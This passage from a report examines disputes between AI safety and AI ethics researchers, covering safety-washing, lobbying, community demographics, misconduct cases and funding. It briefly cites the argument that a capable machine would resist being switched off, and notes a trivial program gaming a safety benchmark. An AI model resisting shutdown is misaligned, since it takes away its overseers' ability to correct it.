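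Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, came closest to a replication, although they used different tests and up to 22 newer models. Models that knew more were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Knowledge was almost unrelated to whether models resisted harmful requests (0.08). When the researchers expanded the group to about 40 models, the correlation for blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16 and the one for harmful requests rose to 0.34. Correlations like these can change a lot with the selection of models, so there is reason for caution about the exact figures in *Safetywashing* too.

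Wang and colleagues also found a cruder way to look safe, which is to always answer "unsafe" on a test that asks a model to judge whether an agent behaved dangerously. A program that does this scores 0.69 out of 1 on the official measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested, though all five could tell safe behaviour from unsafe to some degree.

### Does safety regulation protect the incumbents?

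Licences, audits and safety reports cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so an established company might welcome them. Suspicion of this motive grew in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. If he wanted protection from competitors, we would expect OpenAI to have supported the safety bills that followed.

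Much of the technology industry opposed California's SB 1047, the most important AI safety bill. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared most start-ups. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that it could slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener made many of them, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who by then owned a competitor to OpenAI, supported the bill. The governor vetoed it, complaining that it covered only the largest models. A law designed to protect the companies that build those models would have regulated their smaller competitors instead.

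The companies were more comfortable with milder laws. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it, noting that leading laboratories already did much of this. OpenAI didn't endorse it and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, has similar requirements. While the bill was before the legislature, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried that its fines could hurt smaller companies. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the weaker final version but said they would prefer a federal law.

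By September 2026 the two companies were both backing new AI laws in California. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, and its new position fits the theory better. A law that requires what the leading companies already do changes little for them and may burden a less careful competitor. But a company might also accept modest rules because it thinks they are sensible, or because it expects stricter ones if it refuses.

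Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, divided the companies more sharply. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. Andreessen Horowitz supported the idea, and OpenAI had already asked the White House for relief from state laws. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

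The same division shaped the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wants light regulation and federal pre-emption. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give the money to candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections, as Sledge reports.

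Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the June primary, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Brockman then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit.

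Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. All AI super PACs together spent only $79 million according to a tracker that Stan cites, but it counts only House and Senate races. Leading the Future won with 41 of its 48 candidates, though many of them were in safe seats. Public First won with ten of its 17, including Wiener. If safety laws mainly protected OpenAI, its president and investors would have had little reason to spend millions on defeating the people who write them.

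### Investors and officials against AI safety

Some of the most powerful people in technology treat AI safety as an enemy of the industry. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen compared the movement to the alliance behind Prohibition. He likened worried researchers to the Baptists who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and chief executives who wanted protection from competitors to the bootleggers who profited from the ban. A few months later, his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" listed existential risk and tech ethics among the ideas he considered hostile to progress. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would benefit it and harm start-ups.

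These attacks are strong evidence that AI safety doesn't serve the industry as a whole, but poor evidence on whether it serves particular companies, because Andreessen and Sacks say that it does. They agree on that point with the AI ethics researchers, whose politics they mostly dislike. Neither man is neutral, since both have made money from technology companies that would have to follow the rules.

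Critics of AI safety can reply that this is a quarrel within one elite. NDTV Profit describes both election networks as "unabashed promoters of AI largely backed by tech money". One of the main beneficiaries of Public First's spending was a sitting congresswoman who narrowly survived a challenge from a progressive. Wang argues that talk of catastrophe or a cold war with China favours ideas of safety that suit particular commercial and political interests, and shuts out wider debate. Many voters were more concerned with other issues, such as AI data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day.

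The reply is a fair complaint about who gets to take part. It is less convincing as a defence of the charge that AI safety serves the industry, because it shifts from what helps the industry to how rich the people arguing are. Rich people can disagree about something important. Whether large developers must report dangerous incidents, for example, matters to people who own no shares in them. The reply also doesn't fit campaigners who want to halt AI development, since they belong to neither network.

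### Verdict on each mechanism

Warnings sometimes bring AI companies publicity, as they did with GPT-2. The claim that they also increase sales or investment is conjecture, and by 2026 the warnings were probably turning the public against the industry.

Safety donors and staff helped build the leading laboratories and played a central role at Anthropic. They probably intensified competition between the laboratories, but estimates of how much they sped up AI are speculative, including those by people who took part.

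Some safety research makes products easier to sell, and RLHF is an established example. Companies have also presented gains in general ability as gains in safety. The field as a whole doesn't work this way, because many of the problems that safety researchers study persist or get worse as models become more capable.

The claim that safety regulation protects incumbents does not hold for SB 1047, which most of the largest companies fought. Milder disclosure laws probably cost the leading laboratories little, but the claim that those laws have kept any competitor out is still conjecture.

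## What part did gender imbalance and reports of sexual misconduct play?

AI ethics researchers were complaining about how many white men worked on AI risk years before magazines began reporting sexual misconduct in the movement in 2023, so those reports can't have started the quarrel. The imbalance is real, and it probably added to the researchers' distrust. The misconduct reports raise the separate question of whether a small community with shared donors, homes and employers can deal with complaints against its own leaders.

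### Who belongs to these communities

EA has no membership list, so the best figures on its make-up come from the EA Survey, a voluntary questionnaire.

| Year | People who gave their gender | Men | Women | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,651 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 83.4% |
| 2020 | 1,621 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 81.5% |
| 2022 | 3,245 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 78.0% |
| 2024 | 1,916 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 75.0% |

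These percentages are approximate. The survey's organisers don't know how well respondents represent the movement, and they suspect less committed people often don't reply. About 40% fewer people answered in 2024 than in 2022. Figures from different reports are also hard to compare. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* originally gave the white share as 76%, but the later series gives 81.5% for the same year.

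Women make up a larger share of people who joined recently than of people who joined long ago. That could mean the movement now recruits more women, or that women leave sooner. In the 2024 survey, respondents who weren't men rated their likelihood of being involved in three years slightly lower than men did, averaging 5.41 against 5.58 on a seven-point scale. But people who had already left were unlikely to take the survey.

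The charge of elitism fits the data on education well. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that over 90% of respondents had a degree or were studying for one, and that 20% had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 20 universities. Respondents' politics fit the usual picture of a billionaires' movement less well, since 70% of those surveyed in 2024 placed themselves on the left or centre left.

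Gebru described EA in Wired as an "overwhelmingly white male group". About 52% of survey respondents were white men in both 2022 and 2024, assuming race and gender are unrelated among them. White men were therefore heavily over-represented, though "overwhelmingly" overstates it. Her description fits the large donors described earlier better than it fits the membership, since Cari Tuna is the only woman among those donors.

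Surveys of the rationalists are patchier. The number of respondents to LessWrong's survey has ranged from 61 in 2020 to 3,083 in 2016, according to *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024). Screwtape advertised the 2023 survey in different places to see how many more people each would bring in, so the sample partly reflects where the advertisements ran. In *2022 Survey Results*, 82.7% of respondents were white and non-Hispanic, but only 186 people took part. Roughly nine in ten respondents to the much larger surveys of the early 2010s were men.

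These figures are only a rough guide to AI safety. In the 2024 EA Survey, men were more likely to go into research and women to go into community building and communications, so safety research is probably more male than EA as a whole. Direct evidence is limited. Berg (2024), in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, reports separate surveys of alignment researchers and effective altruists, with about 375 respondents in total.

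Machine learning has much the same problem. AI Now reported in 2019 that women made up 18% of authors at leading AI conferences, a lower share than in any of the EA surveys above. Mitchell's "sea of dudes" remark and Gebru's count of Black people at a conference were complaints about AI in general. Because AI safety shares this imbalance with the rest of the field, the imbalance can't by itself explain why ethics researchers came to single out AI safety. It more easily explains why they objected when a group with this imbalance claimed to speak for all of humanity.

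The most useful comparison would be with the gender balance at the FAccT conference, but reliable figures are hard to find. The best-known critics of AI safety within AI ethics are mostly women, but that is weak evidence of who attends FAccT.

### What the women alleged

In February 2023 TIME published the accounts of seven women connected to EA, who described conduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. TIME interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Other people and documents from the time corroborated the women's accounts. Many of the women spoke anonymously, because a small number of people and organisations control the jobs they wanted. Much of the alleged abuse took place in the San Francisco Bay Area.

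Keerthana Gopalakrishnan said that men at informal EA gatherings had tried three times in one year to talk her into joining a polyamorous group, and had shamed or pressured her when she refused. In November 2022 she wrote on the EA Forum that the culture was hostile to women. One commenter called her post "bigoted" against polyamorous people, another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment", and she took it down. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher, said that when she was 22 a prominent man in the field, nearly twice her age, had defended sexual relationships between older men and very young women, and that she felt he was grooming her. Another woman said that a man who had held significant roles at two EA-aligned organisations recruited her into his polyamorous relationship while she was an undergraduate.

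One case concerned a shared house in San Francisco that had no formal link to EA, though about a third of its residents were effective altruists and it regularly hosted EA events. In late 2021 a woman accused a man who helped run the house of sexual misconduct. His co-leader, a woman who said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, recommended that he step down. Both women said the other residents then turned on the co-leader. The man denied both accusations. Both women said they had reported him to the police, who confirmed receiving two reports but would not say what they had done about them.

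The residents discussed the accusation in a shared document. One of them assumed that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and calculated a 27% to 96% chance of living with someone who had "done something horrible". These figures fit a household of about 31 people. If each has a 1% chance of being guilty, the chance that all 31 are innocent is 0.99^31, or 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that at least one is guilty. But the calculation treats every resident as equally likely to be guilty, so it leaves out the evidence the residents were supposed to be weighing, which was that two women had accused one man in particular.

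Julia Wise handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences. She acknowledged that harassment had happened. She had received about 20 complaints a year over seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. But she questioned whether the movement was responsible, since some of the accused had barely been involved in it, and asked how anyone could tell whether the problem came from the community or from the Bay Area. Nobody can calculate a rate of harassment from her figure without knowing how many people belong to the movement and how many victims never complain.

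Bloomberg published similar accounts from the Bay Area's rationalist scene in March 2023, including Joseph's. Salon (2024) reported further accounts from Joseph and Rochelle Shen, who had run an event space close to the EA community. One complaint was that three researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic had used a shared document to debate whether a woman who raised these problems was mentally ill. Salon treated the women's accounts as part of a long series of allegations about Silicon Valley, which fits Wise's doubt about where the problem lies.

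### What investigators found

Most of the accounts in TIME are still allegations, but one led to a formal inquiry. An unnamed woman had said that an influential figure in EA arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, put her up in his home, and told her he needed to masturbate before seeing her. After the article appeared, Wise told the British board of Effective Ventures (EV), the pair of charities that then ran CEA, that the man was Owen Cotton-Barratt, who sat on that board. He resigned on 11 February 2023.

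EV's boards hired a law firm to investigate and published their conclusions in 2024. They found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that several of them were upset by it. Wise had told him his behaviour was inappropriate before some of the later incidents. The boards also found that in at least one case he kept trying to contact a woman after she had asked him to stop. Cotton-Barratt said this last finding confused him, but he called the overall picture broadly accurate and his actions wrong and harmful. The boards banned him from EV's activities for two years and required him to take training on sexual misconduct.

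The boards also criticised the team that handled the complaints. Wise was friends with Cotton-Barratt, and no rule required her to pass the case to a colleague. She had heard about the job-interview incident in 2021 but didn't alert the full boards until TIME described it. The boards found no clear evidence that the friendship had biased her and decided against disciplinary action. But they ordered the team to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to escalate a case. Wise apologised and said she should have sought a second opinion.

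A later case suggests that those policies did not go far enough. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (2026), Frances Lorenz, who had worked on CEA's conferences, describes a document that a male colleague wrote about her in November 2024. It contained a sexualised account of a rape she had suffered outside work, speculation about her mental health, and a description of his two attempts to ask her out. He sent it to several people, including the chief executive, and at least 11 people at an organisation of about 50 eventually had access to it. Lorenz found out only because a recipient told her. No one investigated for nine months, until she made a formal complaint.

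Lorenz reports that outside lawyers concluded in October 2025 that the document was harassment. CEA kept the man on and told them both to avoid contact in the office they shared, where staff suggested "designated walking paths" and "assigned meal times". She resigned and appealed to the board. A second outside investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The man then left, CEA hired an experienced human resources manager, and Lorenz agreed a settlement that allowed her to speak publicly. The chief executive apologised under her post. He said the document was mainly a complaint about a colleague's behaviour and that staff had felt bound to keep it confidential, but he accepted that CEA had made serious mistakes and that he was among those who had failed to act.

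In October 2026 Lorenz, Sarah Gokhale and a third colleague began collecting confidential reports of harassment and discrimination, mainly in AI safety. Lorenz writes in *Discrimination in AI safety* (2026) that the three plan to ask Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other funders to make minimum standards a condition of their grants. Gokhale says she witnesses harassment and discrimination in the field every week. The project hasn't published its findings yet, so it doesn't show how common such incidents are.

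### Nick Bostrom's email

The movement had suffered another embarrassment a few weeks before the TIME article, when Nick Bostrom published, on 9 January 2023, a message he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list as a student in 1996. In it he wrote that Black people were more stupid than white people, and that he liked that sentence and thought it was true. He also used a racial slur. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he said that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material and that he wanted to get ahead of a smear campaign.

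Bostrom called the email disgusting and said that it had never represented his views and that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He attributed some differences in cognitive ability to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care. He said only that whether genes also contributed to differences between groups wasn't his field and that he would leave the question to experts. He rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood" but supported wide parental choice in genetic screening, including for some enhancements. These passages gave critics new material because the apology did not reject the claim about race itself.

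Oxford University condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible", according to EdCentral, and opened an investigation. In August 2023, the university told Bostrom, in an outcome he quotes, that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. His Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. Its closing statement referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from the university's philosophy faculty, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Any claim that the email caused the closure is conjecture.

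Critics connected the email to Bostrom's published work. VICE's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* pointed out that he had listed "dysgenic pressures" as an existential threat, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children than intelligent ones. That listing was also awkward for anyone answering Gebru and Torres, who trace longtermism back to the early eugenicists. The published work is better evidence for their argument than the email, because Bostrom presented it as scholarship. Neither shows what other people who worry about AI believe about race.

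The email may also have made some people less willing to take part. One EA member wrote on the movement's forum that discussing it was extremely stressful and debating race and intelligence was emotionally very hard. People who feel this way might reasonably avoid a community where such debates keep coming up, even if nobody there means any harm.

### Do missing people mean missing risks?

Since Crawford's 2016 essay, critics have argued that the demographics of those who work on AI risk shape how they rank AI's dangers. The critics reason that people tend to notice the harms that they or those close to them have suffered, so a field made up disproportionately of affluent white men overlooks discrimination and surveillance and worries about the one danger that could also harm its members.

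People's backgrounds probably affect which harms they look for. Buolamwini and Gebru, two Black women, found that face-analysis software failed on Black women when companies with many capable engineers were already selling it. But effective altruists show that people can also care about suffering very unlike their own. Nearly 46% of those in the 2024 survey were vegetarian or vegan, and the movement's largest donors have given more to global health than to AI safety. A critic can answer that animals, future generations and poor people in distant countries are all absent when the altruists make decisions, so none of them can disagree. The diet figures don't rebut this objection, which is that the altruists choose whom to help without having to share any decisions.

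The claim that being a well-off man makes people fear superintelligence is weaker. Most AI researchers have long been well-off men, yet Gebru recalls that many of them laughed at people who feared it. Training, friends and reading probably affect whether people worry about losing control of AI more than gender does. Researchers could test this better by asking men and women of various backgrounds, with the same training, to rank the same list of risks.

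Even if every step of the argument held, it would show only that AI safety neglects some harms, not that extinction is unlikely. It does support the demand that people affected by AI have a say in decisions about it, because even a group that judges the dangers accurately has no special right to decide which ones everyone else should tolerate.

### Nowhere independent to complain

The misconduct cases give critics a separate argument about dependence. In a community where the same people provide jobs, grants, homes and friendships, someone with a complaint may have to take it to a friend of the accused. If the complaint goes badly, she can lose her income, housing and social life at once.

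EV's findings support this directly. One woman was staying in Cotton-Barratt's house when he behaved inappropriately towards her, and the person handling complaints about him was his friend. The women's reasons for staying anonymous in TIME also fit. Some people who have lived in the Bay Area's shared houses for founders and AI researchers argue that, because people look for jobs and investors there, the houses work as extensions of the office but without its legal protections or personnel department.

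Overlapping ties don't explain everything. CEA had a legal team and human resources staff in 2024, and they still did nothing about the document for nine months. It also isn't clear that AI safety is worse than other fields in which careers depend on a few powerful people. Universities and start-ups have protected important men too, and no one has compared the rates. It is well established that CEA, one of EA's central institutions, handled two serious cases badly. The patronage system probably made this more likely, but it is conjecture that it made AI safety worse than the rest of the technology industry.

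Concentrated funding could also make reform easier, because most of the field would have to adopt proper complaint procedures if a handful of grantmakers required them. But complainants would still depend on those grantmakers' goodwill. Gokhale works for Coefficient, one of the funders she and her colleagues hope to persuade, although the group is acting independently of its members' employers.

Some readers will ask whether people who were slow to act against their friends would also be slow to act against AI companies their friends run. That is a fair question, given the staff and money connecting Coefficient, METR and Anthropic, but harassment cases are only indirect evidence on it. A more direct test would be whether reviewers with those ties publish findings that embarrass the companies.

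### Does any of this bear on whether AI is dangerous?

But people can behave badly and still be right. The strength of the argument that a capable machine would resist being switched off depends on its premises, not on who makes it. Lorenz herself still considers AI risk an extremely important problem.

The objection is weaker when outsiders have to take something on trust. A forecast of when AGI will arrive, or a private assessment of a model's dangers, depends partly on the judgement and honesty of the people who made it. If a community punishes members who bring unwelcome news, outsiders have some reason to discount its consensus, because the people who disagreed may have left. The commenter who told Gopalakrishnan that her post would damage the forum's standards of reasoning gave her a reason to stop posting. Outsiders therefore have reason to ask for more of the evidence behind a forecast,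 though this doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

The public record doesn't suggest that these scandals turned ethics researchers against AI safety. The women who described misconduct were mostly current or former members of the EA and AI communities, and journalists publicized their accounts. Gebru based the argument of her *Wired* essay, which came out before the TIME investigation, on demographics, money and ideology. Chowdhury's 2023 complaint about "Doomers" was likewise about who they are and what they overlook. In the academic literature, the confrontational papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found deal disproportionately with how to teach machines what people want. The reports may have hardened opinions that ethics researchers already held, especially in private. To show that, someone would have to count how often these researchers cite the reports in papers, talks and posts,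 and compare that with how often they cite the donors.

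## Was AI ethics funded any differently?

AI ethics also took money from the technology industry, much of it from companies whose products its researchers study. Companies employed many of the field's leading figures and sponsored its conferences. Universities employed many others, and charitable foundations paid for the independent institutes.

### Companies and universities

Several of AI safety's best-known critics, including Gebru, Mitchell and Chowdhury, once worked for large technology companies. Kate Crawford worked for Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker for Google when they founded the AI Now Institute in 2017. A company job gives a researcher a good salary and access to the systems she wants to study, but the company can stop her from publishing.

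Companies were just as visible at FAccT. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) found that Google had sponsored all three conferences held by then, and Microsoft and Facebook two each. Microsoft (2022) listed itself as a sponsor of that year's meeting, where its researchers had 17 accepted papers and nine seats on the steering committee.

Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon also founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study AI's effects on society. Civil liberties groups and universities joined, but some members came to think their presence mainly made the companies look respectable. The human rights group Access Now left because it saw no sign that the partnership had changed the companies' attitudes.

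In universities, company money often supplemented public money. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, much as Open Philanthropy helped pay for the NSF's safety programme. University posts still gave many ethics researchers job security that few people in AI safety had, since a tenured professor keeps her job if she loses a company grant.

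### Foundations

Gebru wanted an institute that didn't depend on companies. DAIR opened in December 2021 with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford, Open Society and Rockefeller foundations and the Kapor Center, according to The Washington Post's *Google fired its star AI researcher one year ago* (2021). DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* lists the same donors except Rockefeller.

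AI Now gave up company money more gradually. InfluenceWatch, a site run by a conservative think tank, lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind among AI Now's past funders. AI Now has been an independent organisation since mid-2022 and no longer accepts corporate donations. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Now Institute* also records a $1.5 million grant in 2017 from Luminate, one of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies.

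The largest commitment came in October 2025, when ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) lists Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation as co-chairs. The coalition covers much more than AI ethics. MacArthur's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists democracy, education, culture, work and security as the coalition's priorities.

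The table shows the main grants with published amounts that went to AI ethics groups. The 2026 figures come from Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* and MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. Data & Society is a research institute in New York. AI for the People is a small non-profit in Brooklyn, and its tax records appear in Grantable's *Ai for the People Inc*.

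| Recipient | Funder | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | Luminate | 2017 | $1.5m |
| AI for the People | Nine grantmakers | 2020 to 2024 | $2.4m |
| DAIR | Four or five foundations | 2021 | $3.7m |
| AI Now | MacArthur | 2026 | $2m |
| AI Now | Humanity AI's shared fund | 2026 | $0.5m |
| DAIR | Humanity AI's shared fund | 2026 | $0.5m |
| Data & Society | Humanity AI's shared fund and MacArthur | 2026 | $3.5m |

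These are small sums by AI safety's standards. In 2022 alone, the FTX Future Fund granted AI safety nearly nine times as much as DAIR started with. Through Humanity AI, ten foundations together have promised about $100 million a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving alone has recently been giving AI safety.

AI ethics will also get only part of Humanity AI's money. The first grants from the shared fund and MacArthur totaled $18 million, of which AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society received $6.5 million. If the coalition divided all its money in the same proportion, which is a guess, groups like these would receive about $36 million a year.

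Philanthropists have therefore probably given AI safety several times as much as AI ethics. A full comparison isn't possible because there is no public total for what companies spend on ethics teams or universities spend on ethics research. Including that spending could greatly narrow the gap or even close it.

### The field's case against its own funding

Ethics researchers have criticised their own field's funders in much the same terms as AI safety's. Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies with the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s spent hundreds of millions of dollars on university research. Tobacco lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and backed studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

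The two researchers examined the published CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They looked for grants or awards from any of 14 large technology companies, then for any financial tie, including a doctoral fellowship or an internship. Forty-nine of the professors had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015. The percentages below leave out professors whose CVs gave too little information.

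| Group | Direct funding from a company | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Professors who work on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Professors with an AI ethics paper | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure counts a summer job twenty years ago the same as a current grant, and it leaves out 16 of the 49 ethics authors. If none of those 16 had a tie, the figure would be 65%. The share with direct funding, 58%, is no higher than among AI professors in general, so the study isn't evidence that companies singled out ethicists.

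The sample also misses much of AI ethics. The study counted a computer scientist as an ethics researcher for a single paper, but left out lawyers, sociologists and linguists such as Emily Bender. Abdalla and Abdalla warned that four elite universities can't represent all of academia. They didn't claim that the companies meant to influence anyone, because no court cases had exposed technology companies' internal documents as they had the tobacco industry's. Their study shows that companies had many opportunities to influence ethics research, but not that the money changed what researchers found.

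In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) identified a study that a company did shape. Pymetrics, which sells software that screens job applicants, gave researchers from Northeastern University money and access to its source code for an audit of the software. The researchers agreed to examine only criteria that the company had set, and the results were published at FAccT in 2021. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive.

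The arrangement let outsiders inspect code that companies usually keep secret. Young and colleagues objected that the public would see FAccT's acceptance of the paper as an endorsement of the product. They wanted disclosure rules like those in medicine, more room for activists, and a conference that encouraged open conflict with powerful companies. Others at FAccT shared some of these worries. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) anonymously surveyed 60 authors, reviewers and organisers, one of whom said that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask" inside companies.

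*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argued that modern AI depends on data and computing power that a few companies control, so academics who want to study it depend on those companies too. Whittaker compared the companies' influence with the US military's hold on science during the Cold War. She also accused companies of neutralising criticism by "funding and elevating their weakest critics", often in AI ethics organisations that took the industry's present form for granted. Her own institute had taken company money, but stopped in 2022.

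Later studies mostly cover AI as a whole. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 27.65% of papers about language technology, and more than a third of those from 2024, had at least one author from industry. *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) cites a count showing that the share of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences with authors from large technology companies rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% a decade later. The paper suggests that researchers refuse money from such companies.

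Company funding shows a different pattern from authorship. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) examined about 49,800 AI papers and found that research funded by large technology companies had a declining presence at top AI conferences but a growing influence on what other researchers cite. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) criticises earlier work for treating authors' affiliations as a measure of influence. A researcher's affiliation shows who paid her, but not whether she would have written something different for another employer.

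Undisclosed ties are a more obvious problem when researchers advise governments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the 17 people who wrote a 2024 policy proposal had not disclosed their links to companies. One of the five was a vice-president at Meta.

### What Google taught the field about patrons

Ethics researchers distrusted corporate sponsors before Gebru left Google. In 2018 academics withdrew from a privacy conference in Amsterdam because one of its sponsors was Palantir, which maintained a database for US immigration enforcement. *The Grey Hoodie Project* first appeared in September 2020, about three months before she left. But Google's attempt to keep its employees' names off the language-model paper gave the field a vivid example, which Young and colleagues cite as evidence that companies censor research that threatens their business.

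Gebru told MIT Sloan that she had hoped to carve out a small safe space inside the company, but "the moment you push a little hard, you're out." She added that the people who survive may be the ones who don't question anything the company finds important. If so, a lack of open censorship doesn't show that researchers are free, because they may already have learned what to avoid. Anyone who reasons this way will not be reassured to hear that AI safety's donors never interfered with a paper. The difficulty with this reasoning is that both interference and its absence count as evidence of control.

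When DAIR opened, Gebru applied the lesson to philanthropists as well. She worried about antagonising a future funder and told the Post, "There's all of these Big Tech billionaires who also are in big philanthropy now." She hoped consulting work would eventually make DAIR less dependent on them. Gebru clearly distrusted both kinds of funder. She and many colleagues probably learned from Google to see funding as control, but Google can't have caused her dislike of EA, which was older.

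A donor usually has less power than an employer, because most donors can only refuse the next grant. Comparing donors to employers is more convincing when one donor dominates a field.

### The charge of inconsistency

Defenders of AI safety can fairly accuse its critics of taking the same kind of money they object to. Four of Humanity AI's ten founding members have drawn on technology money: Omidyar's fortune came from eBay, Mitch Kapor's from the software company Lotus and David Packard's from Hewlett-Packard, and most of Mozilla's income has come from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in its browser. A fifth, the Siegel Family Endowment, belongs to a co-founder of a hedge fund that trades by computer. The Doris Duke Foundation's money came partly from tobacco, the industry to which some critics compare Big Tech.

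Some rich technologists have also taken an interest in both fields. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Eric Schmidt took advice on which academic AI ethicists his private foundation should support. He also invested in Anthropic's first funding round. InfluenceWatch lists the Ethics and Governance of AI initiative among AI Now's past funders. One of that initiative's main donors was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who had also backed OpenAI.

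Company money created an even more direct conflict of interest. Google and Microsoft paid people to study the harms of the companies' own products, whereas Thiel funded MIRI without asking it to assess PayPal. If donors' interests explain why AI safety worries about extinction, then companies' interests should explain why so much fairness research treats discrimination as a technical fault that engineers can fix. Whittaker accepts this conclusion about fairness research, but a critic who rejects it should also be willing to judge AI safety by its evidence instead of its donors.

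### How well the reply holds up

Ethics researchers can reply that the institutes most critical of AI safety no longer rely on company money; AI Now, for example, refuses corporate donations. Researchers can also reply that the foundations funding these institutes differ from AI safety's donors.

Many of the foundations are also much older than the AI industry. Ford is 90 years old and has a $16 billion endowment, so its professional staff choose grants long after the man who made the fortune died. MacArthur and Rockefeller are similar, but Omidyar's and Kapor's philanthropies are quite different.

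AI ethics groups have had several funders. MacArthur, the largest donor to AI for the People, supplied only 24% of the group's recorded grants, while Open Philanthropy supplied about half of all AI safety philanthropy in 2022. But the same few foundations support many of the ethics groups. Omidyar's money reached AI Now through two of its five listed funders in 2024, and Humanity AI now brings several of the others together. A group that offends one foundation may therefore worry about losing funding from the rest.

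AI Now says that its grants are generally not tied to particular projects and that funders don't influence its findings. That fairly describes general support, but MacArthur's $2 million was for AI Now's work on national security and AI. A donor can steer a field by choosing which subject to expand, even if it has no influence on the findings.

None of these foundations is known to have led a funding round at a leading AI laboratory or held a seat on its board, as Tallinn did. They may still have a stake in AI companies. Their grant announcements don't disclose their investments, and an endowment as large as Ford's almost certainly includes some shares in companies that develop AI.

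Ethics researchers have argued about sponsorship in public. FAccT published Young and colleagues' attack on its own sponsors. In 2021 some members complained that authors didn't have to disclose their funding, and by 2023 the ACM FAccT website had pages for a sponsorship policy and for the disclosure of funding sources, though it still had a page for sponsors. But AI safety has also had open disputes, including one over Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, so willingness to criticise patrons doesn't separate the two fields as clearly as the reply suggests.

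## Were university-based safety researchers received better than those funded by philanthropists?

The best-known cases show little sign that AI ethics researchers were kinder to safety researchers with academic standing and independent money. They should have been kinder if patronage was what turned them against AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, who did not depend on AI safety's donors, received some of the sharpest personal criticism, while FAccT, the main AI ethics conference, published a paper on loss of control that those donors had partly funded.

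### Why the groups are hard to separate

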